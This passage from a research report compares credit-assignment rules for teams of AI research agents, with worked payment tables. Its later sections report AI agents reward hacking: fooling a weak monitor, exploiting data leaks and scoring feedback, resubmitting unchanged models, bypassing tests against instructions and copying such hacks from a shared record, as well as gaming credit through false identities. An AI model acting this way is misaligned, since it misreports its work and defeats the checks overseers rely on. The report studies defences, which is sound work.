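With the discount or the Banzhaf value, D gains nothing from a second copy, but the first still earns D 15 or 30 units for no work, and A loses at least half of its reward. These rules protect a market well against a seller who duplicates its own data. On a research record, an agent that copies someone else is a more serious problem. Only the last rule in the table handles it, because the others don't distinguish an original from a copy.

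*Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) reports an experiment with two parties, one holding images of the handwritten digits 0 and 8 and the other holding 2 and 8. The second party added up to four replicas of its own data. When the Shapley calculation used the trained model's accuracy as the value of a coalition, the second party's total payment rose with every replica and the first party's fell. When the researchers changed how they valued a coalition but kept Shapley's formula, the two parties' totals stayed equal.

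Han and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that attribution rules resist replication better when they give more weight to medium and large coalitions. A large coalition is more likely to already include a copy's original, in which case the copy adds nothing. This also explains the row of zeros. Counterfactual credit puts all its weight on the full team, where a copy and its original each add nothing because the other is present, so both get no credit.

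An agent can also gain by dividing its own work among extra accounts, even if nobody copied that work. Suppose C splits its step in Case 2 into two parts, both necessary, and posts them under two names. The 40 units now require three players, and each receives 13.3. C therefore collects 26.7 instead of 20, and A no longer covers its cost. A could respond by splitting the lemma. *Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) showed that the Shapley value and several other standard solutions are vulnerable to this kind of splitting on the internet. They are also vulnerable when several agents pose as one and when an agent hides some of its skills. On a research record, hiding skills would mean withholding results.

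Their remedy, the anonymity-proof core, removes the benefit of these manipulations. The core is the set of divisions that no group of agents could improve on by leaving. Later researchers extended the idea to an *Anonymity-proof Shapley value*. A coalition's value has to depend on the skills its members bring, however many names they use. In Case 2, the operator would pay for the proof step as a whole, however many accounts posted it. This is feasible when someone can list the skills in advance, but on a research record the operator would have to judge whether two posts contain one step or two.

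### Coalitions that nobody has run

A team of *n* agents can form 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 non-empty coalitions. Three agents can form 7, and Agora's 13 agents can form 8,191. If each of Agora's 1,703 contributions were a separate player, the number of coalitions would have 513 digits.

Sampling avoids most of this work. Castro, Gómez and Tejada described a method in 2009 that draws random orders, records what each player adds when it joins, and takes the average. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026), a study of agreements between countries, estimates Shapley values for 80 economies from 120 random orders. That takes at most 9,600 coalition values instead of about 10<sup>24</sup>. An economy's number of treaty partners was a poor predictor of its Shapley value, with a rank correlation of only 0.15. The number of entries that link to a result may be an equally poor predictor of what the result contributed.

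The estimates are still noisy. C's contribution in Case 1 is 20 in half the orders and 0 in the other half, so after 120 random orders its estimated credit of 10 has a standard error of about 0.9. That is nearly half the 2 units by which C falls short of its costs.

Sampling also assumes that the operator can find the value of any coalition it draws. In a data market, that means training a model on less data. In research, it could mean repeating the project without one agent. If every agent in Case 1 spent as much in each rerun as it did the first time, running each of the six missing coalitions once would cost 186 units, more than twice the value of the final result.

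Removing an idea from a finished product takes much less compute, but it measures something different. In AutoScientists, for example, five of six isolated agents found the same change, halving the batch size. If the operator restores the old batch size in the final program, the score drops and the agent that posted the change appears very valuable. If the operator reruns the project without that agent, another agent will almost certainly find the same change, so the missing agent's contribution is close to zero. The first test measures how much the result relies on the idea, while the second also accounts for how easily the team could have replaced the agent that found it. For a rare idea like C's, the two tests would roughly agree.

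When a run is repeated without one agent, the others must also forget that agent's work. Yang and colleagues suggest replaying the original run up to the removed agent's first turn, then having the remaining agents write new messages while the removed agent produces nothing. If the agent joined late, much of the run doesn't have to be regenerated. A acts first in both of our cases, so removing it means repeating everything.

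Replays can be unreliable too. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, points out that feeding an agent its old text does not restore its exact internal state or the state of the files and websites it was using. Zhang recommends repeating the run several times to measure how much the score varies when nothing is changed. Judges add noise as well. Jiang and colleagues had a language model mark the same answers three times at its most deterministic setting. For 22% of the marking criteria, the three marks differed on at least one coalition's answer.

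In general, reading the logs cannot replace a rerun. Zhang proves this with a small example. In essence, an agent consults a tool exactly when some hidden condition holds, and the team always succeeds. Perhaps the tool was essential when the agent used it and would have been harmless when it didn't. Or perhaps the tool was unnecessary when used and would have caused failures at other times. The logs would be identical in both cases, although the tool's average effect is positive in the first and negative in the second. Telling the cases apart requires an intervention or further assumptions about the hidden condition.

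### Four systems that credit language-model agents

Four recent systems apply these ideas to teams of language models. None of them tested agents that could copy one another's results to collect credit. In most of the experiments, the agents had fixed roles within one task. In the other two, which were games, the agents chose their own actions but had no results to copy.

**SHARP.** *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) introduces SHARP, a method for training a planner, which divides a question into subtasks, together with workers that search the web or run code. A single model plays every role. Each agent's reward combines the correctness of the final answer, the validity of its tool calls, and a marginal credit. In SHARP's formula, a worker's marginal credit is simple counterfactual credit, which the system finds by hiding that worker's output and checking whether the answer is still right.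 The planner's credit is based on the average positive credit of its workers. The formula doesn't sample coalitions, although the "S" stands for "Shapley-based" and Zhang's survey describes the method as sampling them.

The researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from MuSiQue, which require several steps of reasoning, and tested it on four question-answering benchmarks. SHARP averaged 32.56%. MATPO, a similar team trained with a shared reward, averaged 30.81%, and a single trained agent averaged 27.89%. The paper's headline gain of 14.05% over multi-agent systems is relative to the average of four such systems, one of them untrained. Relative to MATPO, the best of the four, the gain is 5.7%. On MuSiQue, crediting only the workers raised accuracy from 47.00% to 48.00%, crediting only the planner raised it to 47.60%, and crediting both raised it to 50.76%. Calculating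 credit for every worker call almost doubled the training time per batch, from 684 to 1,345 seconds.

After training, 13% of worker calls had positive credit and 4.4% had negative credit, so hiding any one of the remaining 83% made no difference. Many of those calls were probably useless, but some may have supplied a fact that another worker also supplied, and counterfactual credit is zero in both cases.

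The credit is also only as accurate as the evaluator. In one of the paper's examples of a "harmful" worker, the question was which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. The worker correctly reported that formal parties did not exist yet. When the system hid this report, the planner answered "Democratic-Republican", which was evidently the expected answer, so the worker lost credit for a correct report.

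**CCPO**, a method from Li and colleagues, assigns counterfactual credit in a team of two, where a "Thinker" writes out its reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. To credit the Thinker, they have the Solver answer alone and subtract its score from the team's. If the Solver does equally well alone, the Thinker earns nothing. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so the Solver's reward combines the team's score with its solo score. Li and colleagues say this is not a full Shapley estimate.

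The agents trained on 7,500 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, CCPO beat a shared reward by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for four small models, or 5 to 11 questions. Other results were mixed. On AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, one model improved from 20% to 35% while another fell from 57.5% to 45%. With a different training algorithm, a third model lost 2.6 points on MATH-500. Each figure comes from a single run, and CCPO used extra scoring that the shared reward didn't need, so the evidence that it is better is fairly weak.

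*Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lets self-interested agents negotiate payments. During a task, each agent judges whether its next action will help or harm the others, and asks for or offers compensation. Afterwards, the agents estimate their contributions from the record of the run and settle the payments.

In the simplest test, one agent must spend 1 unit to hold a lever so that another can leave a room and collect 10. The Shapley value gives each of them 4.5, so the agent that leaves should transfer 5.5. Agents without any negotiation always failed, and agents with ordinary negotiation cooperated only sometimes. Agents using the full method cooperated and received payoffs close to their contributions. The method's formula can't explain these payoffs, because it uses the agent's contribution to the full team for every coalition. Since the weights add up to 1, the average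 is just counterfactual credit, and each agent could claim all 9 units of the joint gain. The equal split must have come from the bargaining, or from what the model already knew about Shapley values.

In a second game, four heroes had to defeat a monster. Attacking earned more individual reward than healing or drawing the monster's fire. Agents using the full method shared the less rewarding jobs and played better than agents with ordinary negotiation. A version without the final settlement under-rewarded the hero that mainly drew the monster's fire by about 5 to 6%.

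Hua and colleagues also tried the method on two small programs in ChatDev, a simulated software company with fixed roles. They compared each role's reward with a benchmark based on code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. For a body-mass calculator, the chief technology officer received 25% of the reward, against a benchmark range of 5 to 12%, and the programmer received 25%, against a range of 31 to 47%. The shares for a drawing program matched the benchmark better, but the ranges are so wide that falling within them is weak evidence for the method.

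**Semantic Cooperative Games.** Jiang and colleagues avoid reruns by using a language model to trace support for the final output. For each point the output earned, the model works back through the conversation to the statements that supported it. This gives a logical formula, such as "A and B, or C", and the Shapley values are calculated from this formula. In their worked example, a diagnosis worth 10 points needed either A and B together or C alone, so C receives 6.67 points and A and B receive 1.67 each.

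The test used 50 medical questions. Three agents worked independently on different parts of each one, so exact Shapley values could be calculated for comparison.

| Method | Total error per case, in points | Rank correlation with exact values | Model calls per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0 | 1 | 95.9 |
| Counterfactual credit | 15.08 | 0.575 | 54.8 |
| One overall verdict from a model | 12.90 | 0.479 | 13.7 |
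| Semantic tracing | 6.61 | 0.814 | 13.7 |

Some of the largest errors occurred when two agents had made the same point. In one case, A and B both identified leishmaniasis, a skin infection, but the tracing model credited only A. The researchers also checked 160 traced links from a wider set of workflows by removing the supporting statements and having the agent answer again. In 149 cases the supported statement disappeared as predicted, so most links reflected real dependence, at least in short conversations. It is less clear whether a model could trace ideas as well through twelve days of research.

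The tracing method can keep redundant work from earning credit. In one example, B supplies evidence, C rewrites it, and E answers from B's original. The trace finds one route to the answer through B and E and another through B, C and E. The method drops the longer route because the shorter one is enough, so C earns nothing. The same step would remove D's copy of A's entry if the trace showed its source, and A's lemma would still earn 20 in Case 2. But if E had read only C's version, the only route would run through C, and C would take a third of the credit, as B does when the file history makes it look necessary, unless the tracing model recognised the two versions as the same statement.

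Jiang and colleagues came closest to testing copies when they gave every role in the medical workflow an identical clone. The correlation between counterfactual credit and the exact Shapley values fell from 0.575 to zero. The researchers created the clones themselves, so the test shows how the calculation fails when copies exist, but not how often agents would make copies if they were rewarded for it.

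## How credit rules are gamed, and what the experiments show

An agent can collect undeserved credit by gaming how the team's reward is divided, for instance by splitting its work among several accounts to get a larger share. This takes credit from its colleagues but leaves the team's total score accurate. An agent can also inflate the total by gaming the evaluator, and no rule for dividing credit can correct that. Gaming the evaluator is a form of reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure.

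### A fair share of a false score

Suppose that in Case 1, A's method is really worth 40 points, and A gets the other 20 by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. The evaluator shows 60 points, so payment by increment gives A 60 units. The false points turn what would have been a loss of 10 units after costs into a profit of 10.

The Shapley value doesn't help. Its credits always add up to the measured total, so somebody has to receive the 20 false points.

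The shortcut also affects later agents. C copies the leading entry, which now scores 61, and adds an idea worth 20 real points. If C leaves the shortcut in place, the score rises to 81 and C earns 20. If C removes it, the score stays at 61 and C earns nothing for work that cost 12. With the shortcut left in, the operator pays 81 units for a result worth 61, which cost the agents 62 to produce.

### Park's experiment: three credit rules and a weak grader

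The credit rule may still affect how hard agents try to fool the evaluator. Park tested this in a Stanford course project. Three agents based on Llama-3.1-8B solved programming problems together in a group chat that their instructions described as private. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, secretly read the chat and the finished program and gave a reward between 0 and 1. This monitor never saw the unit tests, which check whether a program works. Park ran those tests separately to measure the true pass rate and did not use the results in training.

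Park compared three credit rules:

- **Joint reward:** every agent receives the monitor's score for the team.
- **Counterfactual credit:** Park regenerated one agent's contribution, left the others unchanged and had the monitor score the result again. The agent receives the original score minus the new one.
- **Separate grades:** the monitor grades each agent's contribution directly.

The agents trained on 200 problems for 240 steps, and Park repeated each condition with five random seeds. The table shows the averages on 50 new problems.

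| Condition | True pass rate | Monitor's reward | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| Team, joint reward | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Team, separate grades | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.25 |
| Team, counterfactual credit | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.03 |

Counterfactual credit almost eliminated the gap between reward and true pass rate. The evidence for this is fairly good, since the gap was smaller than under the joint reward by 2.6 standard errors and smaller than under separate grades by about four. The evidence that counterfactual credit produced better programs than the joint reward is weaker, because the pass rates differ by only 1.5 standard errors.

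The monitor's mistakes suggest an explanation. It gave failing programs an average score of 0.61, not much less than the 0.73 it gave working ones, and it often praised the team's discussion and peer review when the code failed every test. An agent could therefore raise the joint reward, or its own grade, by sounding careful. Under counterfactual credit, the regenerated contribution probably sounds just as careful, so most of the extra reward for sounding careful cancels out.

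But an agent that is more persuasive than its replacement still gains, so this may not be the whole explanation. Another possible cause is Park's formula, which multiplies an agent's credit by how far the team's score was above or below average. When both are negative, the product is positive, so training reinforces a contribution that made a poor answer worse. Counterfactual credit may therefore have trained the agents less strongly to please the monitor. Park gives no pass rate on the new problems for an untrained team, so the rule may have improved the agents' programming or only done less damage than the other rules.

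The experiment used one pair of models and one kind of task. Its agents also wrote a single program together, with no research record to copy from. Counterfactual credit is seriously flawed on a shared record, because a copy reduces the original author's credit to zero.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

Agents also game evaluators when nobody divides a reward among them. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The agents shared their findings and code, and a remote server scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

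Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, using 800 combined hours of work that cost about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data that gave away the right answers, or got the answers from a source other than the weak teacher, such as the scoring server's feedback. In an extreme case, an agent tried many random seeds, kept the luckiest model and used it to train the next one, so gains from luck carried over from each model to the next. The researchers had predicted none of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

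Capping the number of submissions suppressed the hacks only at extreme limits, such as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully. A few well-chosen submissions can reveal a lot if each one returns a precise score. The Ladder algorithm should work better against this kind of leak because it restricts what a submission reveals, but it would not stop an agent from exploiting patterns in the data.

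The researchers detected and disqualified the hacked entries, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). They then tested the two best methods on new kinds of data. The best recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made the model worse at coding. In a trial with Anthropic's production training system, the agents' method produced no significant improvement. The progress was therefore partly real, but an operator that paid by the original score would have paid well for both methods.

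*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a follow-up by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, used stronger defences against gaming. Teams of five agents tried to train faults such as deception and flattery out of small models. The agents submitted trained models without seeing the test questions, and the researchers kept one benchmark hidden throughout. Each agent had to describe its method before seeing any results and couldn't change the description afterwards. A monitor checked that the code matched the description and followed the rules.

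After the runs, another monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent had imitated a benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only the resubmissions worked, and just one reached the top three of its leaderboard. Averaging several evaluations, or requiring a minimum improvement larger than the noise, would remove most of the reward for resubmitting. The true rate may be higher, since the count includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

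### How shortcuts spread through a shared record

When agents share a record, one agent's hack can spread to the others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on this with 20,111 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write special code for them, and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore pass only by breaking the rules. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that some leading models cheated in most cases on problems of this kind, and that more capable models generally cheated more.

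In the team experiments, agents could open a file containing the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Programs that passed the visible tests were labeled "accepted" and the rest "rejected". Of the agents that saw a cheating program labeled "accepted", 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These two figures probably exaggerate the effect of seeing a cheat. The cheats came from real teammates working on the same problem, and if one agent is tempted to cheat on a problem, the others are likely to be tempted too. Vaid also ran an experiment with prepared records, in which only the number of accepted cheats varied. Even then, one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1.

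Luna's 44% cheating rate with no cheat to copy also matters for a credit rule, because describing how to earn acceptance was enough to make many agents cheat. Vaid traced much of the early cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which said that a program counted as accepted if it passed the visible tests. With that sentence, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and instructions without the sentence.

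Rejecting a cheat afterwards gave only partial protection. When Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Other agents can still learn how to pass from a rejected entry. Deleting the entry might work better, but Vaid didn't test this. Early warnings were more effective. After an honest agent named the faulty test and the rule in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, compared with 82% if the record had already labelled it accepted.

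A similarity test may not catch this kind of copying, because every agent that cheated in the first experiment wrote its own code. An operator can reduce later cheating by starting each task in a fresh session. When agents worked on a second problem in the same conversation, with nothing on the record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat broke the rule, compared with 32% of the others. When new agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% broke the rule.

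The choice of model makes a big difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) reports a similar result from an informal trial in which a code repository contained a planted, approved shortcut. In 200 runs of Claude Code, no agent copied the shortcut, but none removed it either. Honest agents may therefore leave a false score in place for others to build on.

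A hack can also persist after the agent that introduced it is gone. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to bypass the tests, then showed those models' programs to agents based on other models. After seeing ten programs from one of the small models, Claude Opus 4.7 used a bypass in 85% of its own programs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77% and GPT-5.5 in under 1%. The researchers then built chains in which each agent learned from the previous agent's passing programs. On hard tasks, some hacks persisted after the model that introduced them had left the chain. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, one hack became more common along the chain as the code comments defending it became more persuasive.

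Hu and colleagues derived a condition for when a rare hack spreads. Suppose each agent reads *k* passing entries, and a small fraction *x* of all passing entries contain the hack. The chance that an agent sees one is about *kx*. If an agent that sees one adopts it with probability θ, then about *k*θ*x* of all attempts produce a hacked entry that passes. If honest attempts succeed with probability *u*, the fraction of passing entries with the hack becomes about

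*x*′ ≈ (*k*θ / *u*) · *x*

so the hack spreads when *k*θ is larger than *u*. Suppose agents read five entries and θ is 10%. On an easy problem, where *u* is 80%, the hacked fraction shrinks by more than a third at each step. On a hard problem, where *u* is 25%, it doubles. Original research is usually closer to the hard problem, because few honest entries succeed and dilute the hacked ones.

Hacks can also affect who gets the next task. In tests by Hu and colleagues, several coordinating models chose an agent more often when it had a record of hacked successes than before it had learned to hack. Reviewing models blocked most hacks, but most reviewers let more through when they could see that a program had passed. Even the strictest rejected some genuine solutions. An operator should therefore hide the score from reviewers and let authors appeal.

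### Taking a larger share of a true score

Even if every score is true, an agent can take more than its share of the credit.

**False identities** are several accounts run by one agent or owner to collect more credit. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no rule giving every account its exact Shapley value can be safe from them. If a result needs all of *n* agents and one of them splits its part among *k* accounts, its Shapley share rises from 1/*n* to *k*/(*n* + *k* − 1). With ten agents, one that uses ten accounts raises its share from 10% to 53%. Under the Banzhaf value, if there are two agents and one uses two accounts, those accounts together earn the same credit as one would. But the split halves the other agent's credit, so an agent could still use a second account to hurt a rival.

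The simplest defence is to credit owners instead of accounts. Tomašev and colleagues recommend strict identity checks on institutions, along with deposits and influence that depends on reputation. These measures put newcomers at a disadvantage, and separate owners can still collude. *Towards Optimal Prior-Free Permissionless Rebate Mechanisms* (2023) proves that, apart from trivial cases, no rule that treats all accounts alike can fully resist both false identities and collusion. The operator therefore needs information from outside the record, such as who pays for each agent's compute.

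**Placing a tweak in the line of descent** lets an agent like B collect part of the credit for C's work, if the rule rewards every ancestor. Similarly, when people pass a question along a chain of contacts and each link earns part of the reward, someone can add an extra account to the chain and collect an extra payment. *Collusion-proof And Sybil-proof Reward Mechanisms For Query Incentive Networks* (2023) shows that no rule for such a chain can have all of the paper's four desired properties, which include a balanced budget and resistance to both false identities and collusion. Its compromise limits the gain from extra accounts to double the honest reward. A research operator can do better by running C's change without B's, which usually takes one evaluation for each suspicious link.

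**Mutual citation** works when a citation gives one agent credit without taking any from another. Under Agora's evidence score, two owners who each post twenty entries based on the other's work can each gain up to 100 points, at 5 points an entry. The operator can prevent this by deducting the source's credit from the citing agent's reward, so that the two owners' gains and losses cancel out. But honest agents then have a reason to conceal their sources. Alternatively, a citation could count only if the citing entry raised the best score. Worthless entries would then earn no credit for their sources, but a lemma that led only to other lemmas would earn nothing until one of them contributed to a measured result.

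**Floods of trivial entries** are a problem wherever each entry earns a reward. Tomašev and colleagues expect this if operators pay for negative results, because agents could run many meaningless experiments to collect the fees. An agent could also falsely report that a good idea failed, to steer rivals away from it. They propose that agents put down a stake, a deposit proportional to the fee requested, and lose it if an audit shows that they fabricated the result or produced it only to collect fees.

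Stakes favour agents with rich owners, who can afford to lock up more money for longer. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) finds the same drawback in a rule that pays in proportion to what each account locks up. Ten accounts with one unit each together earn the same as one account with ten, so false identities bring no benefit, but the reward goes mainly to whoever has the most money.

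The stake also has to be large if audits are unreliable. Suppose a false result would earn *r* and costs nothing to fabricate, and audits catch a fraction *p* of such results. Fabrication stops being profitable when the stake is at least *r*(1 − *p*)/*p*. For a reward of 60 units, like A's in Case 1, the stake must be 60 if audits catch half of all false results and 180 if they catch a quarter.

Honest agents bear some of this cost because audits sometimes reject true results. If an audit wrongly rejects 5% of true results and A then loses both its reward and its stake, A's average profit falls from 10 to 4 with a stake of 60. With a stake of 180, A loses 2 on average and does better not to start. More accurate audits allow smaller stakes, so an operator should usually spend money on them before asking for larger stakes.

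### Paying after replication

An operator can also wait to pay until somebody else has reproduced the result. Tomašev and colleagues describe a way to do this automatically:

1. When a new finding starts to earn royalties, the system holds part of them in escrow, where the author can't reach them.
2. The system offers an independent laboratory a replication bounty, which is a payment for trying to reproduce the finding.
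3. If the laboratory succeeds, the system releases the money to the author.
4. If it fails, the system updates the record and notifies everyone whose work depends on the finding.

The author and the replicator may collude. Suppose the operator holds back 30 of A's 60 units and pays the replicator a bounty of 3. If A's result is false, A can offer the replicator far more than 3 units to confirm it, and both still profit. Tomašev and colleagues would therefore choose replicators at random, hide the author's identity from them, and require each to commit to a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Agents caught colluding would lose their stakes, their reputation and their access to the system. The researchers think these measures would make collusion highly unlikely, but nobody has tested the scheme, and its success depends on how often the operator catches colluders.

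Using several replicators helps but has a drawback. Suppose a dishonest owner controls 20% of a large pool of replicators, and an honest replicator wrongly rejects a true result 5% of the time.

| Replication rule | Chance that the dishonest owner can force approval | Chance of rejecting a true result when all replicators are honest |
|---|---|---|
| One replicator | 20% | 5% |
| Two of three must confirm | 10.4% | 0.7% |
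| All three must confirm | 0.8% | 14.3% |

Three replicators cost three times as much as one. Requiring all of them to agree gives the best protection against collusion, but it rejects one true result in seven. These figures assume that replicators make errors independently, but replicators based on the same model may make the same honest mistake.

The bounty should be the same whether the replication succeeds or fails, because otherwise replicators have a reason to favour one verdict. They also need different test data, because rerunning a hacked program on the same flawed evaluator will produce the same false score. In the study by Wen and colleagues, some methods that exploited patterns in the data did well even on the separate test sets meant to check generalisation, so the researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

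Delaying payment also has drawbacks. With 30 units in escrow, A has spent 50 and received only 30, so it is 20 units short until the replication is complete. An agent with a small budget may be unable to start the work. When the reward is a training signal, the operator can postpone the update until after the check, but this slows training. The operator can't easily apply the reward first and reverse it if the check fails, because later updates will have built on the changed weights.

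The operator doesn't need to hide A's result during the wait, and hiding it would stop C from starting. Agents can also do worse when shared findings are removed entirely. In one of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, agents closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect safety score with a shared forum and 17.1% without it, although each figure comes from a single run. Vaid recommends labelling a program as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. But even with no labels and no sentence about acceptance, 54 of 84 agents copied a cheat they saw on the record. Hidden tests should therefore run before other agents see an entry, whenever the tests are quick enough.

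### Taking credit back from results built on a false one

Some false results will pass every check and be discovered only after others have built on them. Tomašev and colleagues propose "cascade withdrawal", in which the system withdraws an invalid finding along with the claims that depend on it. They don't specify what should happen to credit that later authors have already received.

Taking it all back would be too harsh, because in the version of Case 1 with 20 false points, C would lose its whole reward after spending 12, even though its idea is still worth 20 real points. A better approach is to remove the shortcut and recalculate each increment. A's method is then worth 40, B's change 1 and C's idea 20, so only A has to repay anything. But the operator has to rerun the later entries, and C still loses its whole reward if its idea works only together with the shortcut.

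The risk of losing credit gives C a useful reason to check A's result before building on it, but it may also discourage C from building on anything new. Suppose C loses its whole reward if A's result proves false. If C otherwise receives the full 20 units, the work is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing them is below 40%. With an upstream share of 0.375, C receives only 12.5 units, and a risk of just over 4% makes the work unprofitable. An operator that combines a high upstream share with full withdrawal of credit would therefore stop most refinements like C's.

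Somebody also has to report the false result, but under payment by increment, an agent that removes a shortcut lowers the score and earns nothing. The operator should therefore pay a separate fee for reports that prove correct. If the fee is smaller than the credit the operator recovers, two agents can't profit by having one plant a flaw and the other report it. The operator can be sure of recovering that credit only if it is still in escrow or covered by a stake.

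## Putting a rule together and testing it before use

Credit by increment gives A nothing for the lemma, and an upstream share doesn't stop a false result from earning credit. An operator can combine parts of several rules to cover more of these gaps. The rule below is an untested illustration.

1. A result earns its increment over the last rewarded score, provided the increment is at least 5.
2. The author keeps 60% of the increment. The other 40% goes to the authors of the earlier results it actually used. An author who used nobody's work keeps everything.
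3. An entry that changes an earlier one and gains less than 5 counts as a copy of it, so it collects no upstream share.
4. The operator holds every payment until an independent agent has replicated the result.

In Case 1, A earns 60 for its method and B earns nothing. C's increment is measured from 60, so it is 21. C keeps 12.6 and A receives the other 8.4, which brings A's total to 68.4. In Case 2, C keeps 24 of its 40 units and A receives 16 for the lemma. These payments cover every cost and add up to the final score.

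The margins are thin. C's profit in Case 1 is 0.6, which is 60% of the point that B added, and A's profit on the lemma is 1. If the operator cut every payment by 5% to pay for the replications, C would receive 11.97 for work that cost 12. The share of 0.4 also works here partly because it was chosen with these two cases in mind. With this minimum step, any share between 0.375 and 0.429 covers all the costs.

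### Every rule on the same two cases

The table leaves out auctions and buyouts, whose payments depend on what agents bid or ask, and bonuses for reaching a target, which require the operator to know what score is possible. A dash means the calculation ignored B's point.

| Rule | A, Case 1 | B, Case 1 | C, Case 1 | A, Case 2 | C, Case 2 | Costs not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest best takes all | 0 | 0 | 81 | 0 | 40 | A in both cases |
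| Each agent earns the score it reached | 60 | 61 | 81 | 0 | 40 | A in Case 2 |
| Equal split | 27 | 27 | 27 | 20 | 20 | A in Case 1 |
| Counterfactual credit, in full | 81 | 1 | 20 | 40 | 40 | None |
| Counterfactual credit, scaled to the budget | 64.3 | 0.8 | 15.9 | 20 | 20 | None |
| Grants equal to costs | 50 | 0 | 12 | 15 | 12 | None |
| In proportion to difficulty | 65.3 | 0 | 15.7 | 22.2 | 17.8 | None |
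| Increments | 60 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 40 | A in Case 2 |
| Increments, minimum step of 5 | 60 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 40 | A in Case 2 |
| Increments on a logarithmic scale | 44.7 | 1.2 | 35.1 | 0 | 40 | A in both cases |
| First author protected against gains below 5 | 61 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 40 | A in Case 2 |
| Bargain after all the work | 70 | – | 10 | 20 | 20 | C in Case 1 |
| Bargain after A's work, before C's | 64 | – | 16 | 14 | 26 | A in Case 2 |
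| Bargain before any work | 64 | – | 16 | 21.5 | 18.5 | None |
| Increments, upstream share of 0.4 | 68 | 1 | 12 | 16 | 24 | None |
| 61% of C's profit to A | 64.9 | 1 | 15.1 | 17.1 | 22.9 | None |
| 60% of C's increment, less 5, to A | 67 | 1 | 13 | 19 | 21 | None |
| 40% passed to the recorded parent | 63.6 | 5.4 | 12 | 16 | 24 | None |
| PageRank on the recorded links | 38.4 | 27.6 | 14.9 | 26 | 14 | A in Case 1 |
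| Shapley value | 70.5 | 0.5 | 10 | 20 | 20 | C in Case 1 |
| Shapley value, dependencies read from file history | 67.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 20 | 20 | C in Case 1 |
| Shapley value, prerequisites always first | 60 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 40 | A in Case 2 |
| 78% Shapley value, 22% prerequisites first | 68.2 | 0.6 | 12.2 | 15.6 | 24.4 | None |
| Combined rule | 68.4 | 0 | 12.6 | 16 | 24 | None |

Eleven rules cover every cost, so these two cases alone don't show which is best. Several of the other rules need information the operator may not have, such as C's costs or a list of subtasks, and counterfactual credit fails once somebody copies A's entry. The combined rule avoids these problems but has others.

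### Releasing one result in four parts

Suppose C has finished its 21-point refinement of A's method and releases it in four parts of 5.25 points each, all of which clear the minimum step. If the operator splits the upstream share equally among all earlier rewarded results in the line, C's own earlier parts count among those results.

| Part | Best score afterwards | Upstream share | Who divides it | A receives |
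|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.25 | 2.1 | A | 2.1 |
| 2 | 70.5 | 2.1 | A and part 1 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 75.75 | 2.1 | A and parts 1–2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 81 | 2.1 | A and parts 1–3 | 0.525 |
| Total | | 8.4 | | 4.375 |

A receives 4.375 units instead of 8.4. C collects the 4.025 difference on top of its 12.6, which raises its profit from 0.6 to about 4.6 without any extra work. A still makes a profit in Case 1, but the same trick leaves it with a loss in Case 2. If C can release its 40 points in two halves, A receives 8 units from the first and 4 from the second, a total of 12 for a lemma that cost 15.

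Agents can only split a result if it has usable intermediate versions. A mathematical bound is easy to split because anyone who has proved a strong bound can post a weaker one first. In *Who Moved the Frontier?* (November 2026), Zanolini and Le studied payment in open research contests, including better.codes, where a program checks proofs of security bounds. One solver on better.codes improved the record five times in a row by 0.01 bits. Splitting is harder in machine learning because each weaker version may need its own training runs.

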